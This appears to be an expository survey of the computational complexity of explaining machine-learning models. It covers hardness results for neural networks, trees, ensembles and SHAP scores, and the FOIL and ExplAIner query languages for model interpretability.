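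MLPs are hard to explain because they can imitate any Boolean circuit. ReLU units compute "not" and "and" with the same kind of sums as the graph neural networks built from formulas, and "or" can be built from those two. A computer can quickly turn any circuit into an equivalent MLP, so problems that are hard for circuits are also hard for MLPs.

The proof for minimum change uses vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. The network has one feature per node and outputs yes if the selected nodes touch every edge. It outputs no for the all-zeros input, which selects no nodes, so the minimum number of flips needed to get a yes is the size of the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

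Nobody trains networks like these, and a trained network could be easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues call this focus on the worst case a limitation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, defend it, arguing that it shows which problems can be solved without further assumptions about the network. They accept that trained networks might have some helpful structure, but read the experiments so far as evidence against it.

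### Does depth make a network harder to explain?

The complexity classes in the table do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs for MLPs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which measures how one part of the input, the parameter k, affects the difficulty of a problem separately from the rest.

For example, an algorithm can find a vertex cover of k nodes in about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph, which is fast for small k even if the graph is huge. Clique, which asks for k nodes that are all connected to each other, is also NP-complete, but most theorists believe that no algorithm for it has a running time that splits into a factor depending only on k and a polynomial in the size of the graph. The W-hierarchy sorts problems like clique into levels. The researchers used a variant called W(Maj), whose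 levels correspond to circuits of majority gates. Roughly, level t allows up to t large gates on any path through the circuit.

Here k is the number of features that one may flip. The theorem also limits each weight to about as many digits as the logarithm of the number of neurons, whereas the Transformer proof allowed arbitrary precision. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, minimum change is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore in level 10 for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If level 11 contains problems that level 10 does not, as theorists assume but have not proved, then 6-layer networks are easier to explain than 36-layer ones.

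The two bounds are too far apart for the theorem to show that a 12-layer network is harder to explain than a 6-layer one. The theorem also doesn't imply that shallow networks are easy to explain, since Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

### Model size and unrealistic inputs

"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of the model, and a decision tree may have to be far larger than a neural network that computes the same function. For example, a tree that decides whether the number of 1s among 20 features is even needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million, while a small neural network can do the same.

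Subercaseaux concludes that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The hardness results for neural networks also apply to any type of model that can express logical formulas compactly, and models of other types must be either enormous or inaccurate on some tasks. Rudin has argued that we should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that so many models come close to the best accuracy that some of them are likely to be interpretable.

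Subercaseaux replies that such a model may not exist. Deep networks have passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, while even 25% seems hard for decision trees to reach. But photographs favour this argument, and Rudin's advice is about fields like medicine, criminal justice and lending, where the inputs are often tables of recorded facts. The theorems show that some functions need huge trees, but not whether these fields involve such functions.

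Another objection is that a sufficient reason has to cover unrealistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A set of pixels is a sufficient reason only if it fixes the answer for all values of the other pixels, including values that turn the image into a cat. Adding a second model that recognises realistic inputs can exclude such images, but that model will often be a neural network, and the explanation then becomes as hard to compute as it would be for the network. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time for the tree alone but is NP-hard once the network is added.

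### Scores, probabilities and neighbours

The Chilean group later studied other kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, which are popular in practice and divide the credit for a decision among the features. If the input's features are revealed one by one, a feature's score is the change in the expected answer when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In the perceptron example, if unknown features are fair coin flips, the scores are 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24. The second and third features get the same score despite their different weights because they affect the decision in the same way.

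In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020), Arenas and colleagues connected these scores to counting:

number of accepted inputs = 2ⁿ × (model's answer − sum of the scores)

For the example, this gives 8 × (1 − 9/24) = 5. Computing SHAP scores is therefore enough to count accepted inputs, so the scores are hard to compute for any model whose accepted inputs are hard to count, including perceptrons. They are easy to compute for circuits in which the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together and the inputs of an "and" gate share no features. Decision trees can be rewritten as such circuits. The extended version, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), shows that under standard assumptions the scores can't even be approximated efficiently for simple formulas that join several "and" clauses with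 "or".

Sufficient reasons can also be too long to be useful. One remedy is to look for features that fix the answer with high probability instead of certainty. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, the threshold is 1,250, and every feature of the input is 1. A sufficient reason needs 251 features, but the first feature alone fixes the answer with probability above 99.9999%.

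For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues had shown in 2022 that this remedy makes explanations harder to compute. A minimal sufficient reason is easy to find in a tree by dropping features one at a time as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the answer. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal probabilistic sufficient reason unless P = NP. Dropping features one at a time fails because the probability of getting the same answer can fall when one feature is dropped and rise again when another is.

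Linear models turned out to be easier to explain. If the required probability may shift slightly, for example from 95% to 94.9997%, a randomised algorithm finds a smallest explanation in polynomial time. It sorts the features by importance and estimates the probabilities by sampling. Linear models were the first type of model with such a guarantee, although the proof assumes that the unknown features behave like independent coin flips.

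In 2025, Barceló, Subercaseaux and others extended the analysis to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority label of the most similar training examples. How hard these are to explain depends on whether the features are discrete or continuous, and on how the classifier measures distance.

### Ensembles, additive models and circuits

Other groups have applied the same approach to many more models. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues credit Barceló and colleagues with first proposing it. They found that decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, can be harder to explain than decision trees despite looking simple. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, a 2026 survey by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, reports that some explanations are hard even to approximate, which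 matters for laws that grant people a right to an explanation.

Many widely used classifiers are ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that ensembles of decision trees are as hard to explain as neural networks on all four queries. They remain hard to explain even when the trees are small, but using only a few trees makes the task easier, because a computer can merge them into a single tree of manageable size. Ensembles of linear models are hard to explain even with only two models, because two thresholds can together test whether a sum hits an exact target, and finding a selection of numbers with a given sum is NP-complete.

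Additive models compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of explaining these models depends on the type of input, unlike for trees or neural networks. To test a sufficient reason, an algorithm needs the lowest and highest values that each function can take. If every feature has a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all, and even smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find. With continuous features, smallest sufficient reasons are still easy to find if the functions are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, but hard to find if each function is a neural network.

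Adolfi and colleagues studied circuits, which are sets of neurons inside a network that reproduce its behaviour when all the other neurons are switched off. Researchers search for small circuits to understand how a model works. Finding a circuit of limited size is NP-complete if it has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. The problem remains hard in shallow networks and is also hard to approximate.

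Adolfi and colleagues also found that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach a weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit for any given input. Such a circuit contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain superfluous neurons. They suggest that popular methods find this kind of circuit when they prune a network one component at a time, which would explain why the resulting circuits often look right on the tested inputs and fail on others.

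## Can one query language express the explanations people want?

People ask many more questions about a model's decisions than the four queries in the 2020 comparison. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank treats married and unmarried people alike. No single kind of explanation suits every case, and writing a new algorithm for each question would be a lot of work. Databases avoid this problem with query languages such as SQL, in which users state what they want to know and the system works out how to find it.

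In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) proposed such a language for machine-learning models, called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic).

### A logic with two predicates

FOIL is first-order logic over a model's partial instances, in which each feature is 1, 0 or undefined (⊥). A model with seven features has 3⁷ = 2,187 of them. The logic has two basic predicates:

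- Pos(x) is true if x has no undefined features and the model answers yes.
- x ⊆ y is true if y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1, 0, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0, 1), but not (1, 0, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 1).

Formulas refer only to the model's answers, not to its inner structure, so the same query works on both a decision tree and a neural network.

The paper's example is a bank whose model uses seven features of an applicant. The fifth is having children and the sixth is being married. The question "could a married person without children get a loan?" becomes

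∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

To define a sufficient reason, it helps to have a formula Full(x), which says that x has no undefined features. In FOIL this is ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y), meaning that nothing in x is left to fill in. Then y is a sufficient reason for the model's answer on x if

Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)))

In words, y is part of x, and every completion z of y gets the same answer as x.

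FOIL can also check for one kind of bias. Suppose that some features, such as gender or marital status, are protected. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. FOIL has no names for individual features, so the user supplies two partial instances that leave the protected features undefined: u, which has a 0 everywhere else, and v, which has a 1 everywhere else. Two applicants x and y agree on all unprotected features if

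∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y))

The model is biased if two applicants agree in this sense but only one gets a yes. Arenas and colleagues offer this check only as an example, since it misses many other forms of unfairness. A model can pass it and still discriminate through an unprotected feature correlated with a protected one.

### Which queries are easy to answer?

The number of partial instances grows exponentially with the number of features, so trying them all is impractical, and an algorithm has to examine the model's structure instead. To check whether a decision tree ever outputs "yes", for instance, it only needs to look for a "yes" leaf. The researchers measured complexity as database theorists do, by fixing the query and letting the model and the input vary.

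They proved that every existential or universal query can be answered in polynomial time on decision trees. An existential query checks only whether suitable partial instances exist, while a universal query checks whether all partial instances meet some condition. Queries that mix the two can be much harder. For example, an input is stable if flipping any single feature leaves the model's answer unchanged. Deciding whether a partial instance has a stable completion that gets a yes is NP-hard even on decision trees.

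The proof turns a logical formula into a tree. For example, the formula "(p or q) and (not p)" has two clauses, so its tree has two switches, s₁ and s₂, in addition to the features p and q. The tree tests s₁ first, and if s₁ is 0, it outputs yes only when "p or q" is true. Otherwise it tests s₂, and if s₂ is 0, it outputs yes only when "not p" is true. If both switches are 1, it outputs yes. When both switches are fixed at 1 and p and q are left undefined, every completion gets a yes, and flipping p or q never changes that. Flipping a switch makes the output depend on that switch's clause, so a completion is stable only if it makes both clauses true, as p = 0 and q = 1 do. Finding a stable completion therefore means finding values that satisfy the formula, which for formulas with many clauses is the standard NP-complete problem.

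Existential queries are easy to evaluate on trees, but they can't even express Full(x). An existential statement that is true in a small structure stays true when the structure grows. The partial instance (0) is full in a model with one feature. In a model with two features it corresponds to (0, ⊥), which isn't full, but any existential formula true of (0) would also have to be true of (0, ⊥).

The researchers therefore added Full to the existential fragment, along with two other ready-made predicates. AllPos(x) is true when every completion of x gets a yes, and AllNeg(x) is true when every completion gets a no. Queries in this extended fragment, and their negations, can express sufficient reasons. These queries can be evaluated in polynomial time on perceptrons, but some of them are NP-hard on decision trees.

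The difference comes from one type of question: can we fill in more of a partial instance so that the answer is certain, without contradicting either of two other partial instances? On a perceptron, every feature adds its own weight to the total, so an algorithm can choose the best permitted value for each feature separately. On a tree, one feature's value affects which other features matter.

Any fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time on complete ordered binary decision diagrams if the number of nodes per feature stays below a fixed bound. In these diagrams, every path tests all the features in the same order. They can represent some functions that need enormous decision trees, such as the parity of 20 features. A diagram for parity needs at most two nodes per feature, one for an even count of 1s so far and one for an odd count.

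Arenas and colleagues also built a prototype for existential and universal queries. They tested it with 60 random queries on 24 decision trees trained on random data, with 10 to 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. Queries took 0.213 seconds on average on a modest personal computer, and none took more than 2.5 seconds. Running time depended most on the number of features. The test did not include the queries that the theory predicts to be hard.

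A second layer of the prototype accepts more readable queries and numerical features. If a tree splits ages at 16 and 24 and the query mentions 18, the system divides ages into four intervals and encodes them as yes/no features. Each of 20 handwritten queries took less than a second on trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on data about school students.

### Two flaws in FOIL

The perceptron from the previous section computes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". On the input (1, 1, 1), its minimal sufficient reasons are (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, 1, 1), and only the first is minimum. (The abbreviation MSR means "minimal sufficient reason" in the 2021 paper but "minimum sufficient reason" in the 2020 paper.)

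FOIL can express "minimal" by requiring that no sufficient reason lies strictly below y in the order ⊆. In this order, (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, 1, 1) are incomparable, since neither is part of the other. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proved that no FOIL formula can express "minimum", even if the models are all decision trees.

Their proof uses a model that divides the features into two blocks and outputs yes if either block consists entirely of 1s. If every feature is 1, each block is a minimal sufficient reason. The second block is also a minimum sufficient reason if the blocks are equally long, but not if it is one feature longer than the first. A formula with a fixed number of nested quantifiers can distinguish block lengths only up to some limit. For longer blocks, it gives the same answer in both cases, so one answer is wrong.

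Some FOIL queries are also too hard to evaluate. NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy. A Σ₂ᵖ question resembles a game in which one player makes a choice and an opponent replies, and each further level adds another move. Every FOIL query belongs to some level when the model is a decision tree, but for every level there is a FOIL query at least as hard as anything in it.

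The proof uses a game in which two players take turns filling in blocks of a tree's features, and one player tries to make the tree output yes. A FOIL formula can state that this player has a winning strategy, using one quantifier per move. The last move is easy to check on a tree, but adding more moves still raises the problem to higher and higher levels of complexity.

This matters in practice because SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, are often fast even though the problem is NP-complete. A query that needs only a moderate number of solver calls may therefore be practical. But unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt, even a polynomial number of calls is not enough for queries from high in the hierarchy.

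### Counting features and searching for better answers

Arenas and colleagues fixed the first flaw by adding a predicate x ⪯ y, which is true when x has at most as many defined features as y. Writing x ≺ y for "strictly fewer", they could define a minimum sufficient reason as a sufficient reason y such that no z ≺ y is also a sufficient reason. The new predicate can't replace ⊆, because it ignores which features are defined.

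Formulas that use only these two predicates do not refer to the model, and any fixed one takes polynomial time to evaluate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove this in *EXPLAINER* by counting patterns. For example, comparing (1, ⊥, 0, 0) with (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) feature by feature gives the pattern (1, 1) once, (⊥, 1) once and (0, ⊥) twice. Whether such a formula is true depends only on these counts, so evaluating it reduces to simple arithmetic with a few whole numbers.

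Adding a predicate can't make FOIL's hard queries easier, so the researchers also had to restrict quantification. In their first new language, DT-FOIL, "for all" and "there exists" range only over the nodes or "yes" leaves of a decision tree, except in formulas that do not mention the model. Each node stands for the partial instance that records the tests on the path to it. AllPos(x), for example, now means that every leaf compatible with x is a "yes" leaf. A tree has far fewer nodes than partial instances, so every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time. This also means that DT-FOIL can't express minimum sufficient reasons unless P = NP.

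Q-DT-FOIL adds unrestricted quantifiers, but doesn't allow "for all" and "there exists" to alternate. Its queries fall in the Boolean hierarchy, which contains the problems that combine a fixed number of NP questions with "and", "or" and "not", such as whether one formula can be made true and another can't. A fixed number of SAT calls is therefore enough to check a proposed explanation. Finding one can be harder, because for some Q-DT-FOIL formulas no polynomial number of calls is enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

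OPT-DT-FOIL is designed for finding explanations. A query has the form min[φ, ρ], where φ defines what counts as an explanation and the order ρ defines which explanations are better. The algorithm uses a SAT solver to find any explanation, then a better one, and continues until no better one exists.

For "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" on the input (1, 1, 1), the solver might start with (1, 1, 1) itself, which is trivially a sufficient reason. A call for one with fewer features might return (⊥, 1, 1), and another might return (1, ⊥, ⊥). The next call fails because the only partial instance with fewer features is (⊥, ⊥, ⊥), which doesn't guarantee a yes, so the answer is (1, ⊥, ⊥). If ρ were ⊂ instead of ≺, the search could stop at (⊥, 1, 1), which is minimal. The researchers proved that for every order the language allows, the number of improvements is at most polynomial in the number of features.

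Users can choose an order that ignores a feature such as gender. They can ask for a sufficient reason that two inputs share, or for a second explanation that doesn't contain the first. They can also turn a search for the smallest change that alters the answer into a search for the largest change that doesn't, by reversing the order and changing φ to require the same answer.

### What the queries found in images of digits

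Arenas and colleagues tried their implementation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after turning each image into 784 black or white pixels. They trained decision trees with 500 leaves to distinguish one digit from all the others.

For an image of a 1, the minimum sufficient reason consisted of white pixels in a slanted vertical stripe and black pixels around it, which is roughly what a person would look for. Less reassuringly, adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification. An image of an 8 also kept its classification after every pixel was flipped.

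They also computed a determinant feature set, a set of features whose values determine the model's answer on every input. For a tree trained to recognise the digit 1, pixels around the centre of the image were enough. The researchers suggest that one could therefore crop the borders to simplify the dataset.

In tests on random data, the implementation took seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. Finding minimal sufficient reasons took longer on larger trees, while the time to find the largest harmless change seemed to depend only on the number of features. The implementation handles every query in the paper, but not the whole language. The general method for evaluating formulas that don't refer to the model takes polynomial time in theory, but its constants are far too large for practical use, so the researchers wrote separate encodings for the predicates they needed.

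### Beyond decision trees

The 2026 paper removes the dependence on trees. Its language, ExplAIner, has AllPos, AllNeg, ⊆ and ⪯ as basic predicates, and none for nodes or leaves. Each type of model needs its own method for checking AllPos and AllNeg.

ExplAIner has three layers. Formulas in the first layer use only ⊆ and ⪯. The second adds AllPos, AllNeg and "there exists". It allows "for all" only over partial instances with a single defined feature, and there are just two of these per feature. The third combines second-layer formulas with "and", "or" and "not". If a computer can check AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time, second-layer queries are in NP and third-layer queries are in the Boolean hierarchy. Opt-FOIL adds minimisation to the second layer, as OPT-DT-FOIL does for decision trees.

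| Language | Models | Cost of a fixed query |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | Any Boolean model | On trees, can be hard for any level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| DT-FOIL | Decision trees | Polynomial time |
| Q-DT-FOIL | Decision trees | Fixed number of SAT calls to check an explanation |
| OPT-DT-FOIL | Decision trees | Polynomial number of SAT calls to find an explanation |
| ExplAIner | Any with easy AllPos and AllNeg | Fixed number of SAT calls to check an explanation |
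| Opt-FOIL | Any with easy AllPos and AllNeg | Polynomial number of SAT calls to find an explanation |

The condition holds for decision trees and for the circuits on which SHAP scores are easy to compute. It also holds for perceptrons, where an algorithm can test AllPos by giving every undefined feature its least favourable value. If only one of the two predicates is easy to check, the guarantee still applies to all ExplAIner queries that don't use the other.

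Arenas and colleagues show that ExplAIner can express all the explanations they consider, including which features are relevant. A feature is relevant if it occurs in some minimal sufficient reason. The obvious definition ("there is a sufficient reason that contains the feature and has no smaller one inside it") alternates "there exists" with "for all", which ExplAIner does not allow. They found an equivalent definition without the alternation, in which a feature is relevant if some sufficient reason contains it and is no longer sufficient without it. For "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" on the input (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, although none occurs in every sufficient reason.

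### Neural networks and other limits

The guarantees do not extend to multilayer perceptrons. Checking AllPos means checking whether a partial instance guarantees a positive classification. This problem is coNP-complete for these networks, so they fail the condition unless P = NP.

A better proof could not remove this limit for every query. Deciding whether a network's answer has a sufficient reason with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If a polynomial number of SAT calls were enough to find a minimum sufficient reason, they would also be enough to decide this, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A minimal sufficient reason is easier to find, because the method used on trees, dropping features one at a time, takes only one SAT call per feature.

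Solvers can still explain some neural networks, one kind of explanation at a time. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) studied changes that guarantee a different answer even if some other features vary. For example, "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" rejects the input (0, 1, 0), but setting x₃ to 1 and keeping x₂ at 1 guarantees acceptance, whatever x₁ is. They computed such explanations for ensembles of decision trees and for ReLU networks, and found the method efficient on their benchmarks. The explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single altered input. These results cover particular models and one kind of explanation, so they don't provide the general guarantee that ExplAIner gives for trees.

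FOIL and its successors also assume yes/no features and two possible answers. The 2021 prototype could translate numerical features into yes/no ones, but the theory doesn't cover numerical features directly. FOIL can't express SHAP scores either. Arenas and colleagues explain that this would require a way to go through all sets of features and count the completions that get a yes.

For future work, Arenas and colleagues propose extending the 2026 framework to more than two classes and to non-Boolean features, and looking for more types of model for which AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check. They also want to borrow query optimisation from databases, so that a system could reuse work when several explanations share a subquery. Another goal is to let users list, rank and compare alternative explanations instead of receiving only one.
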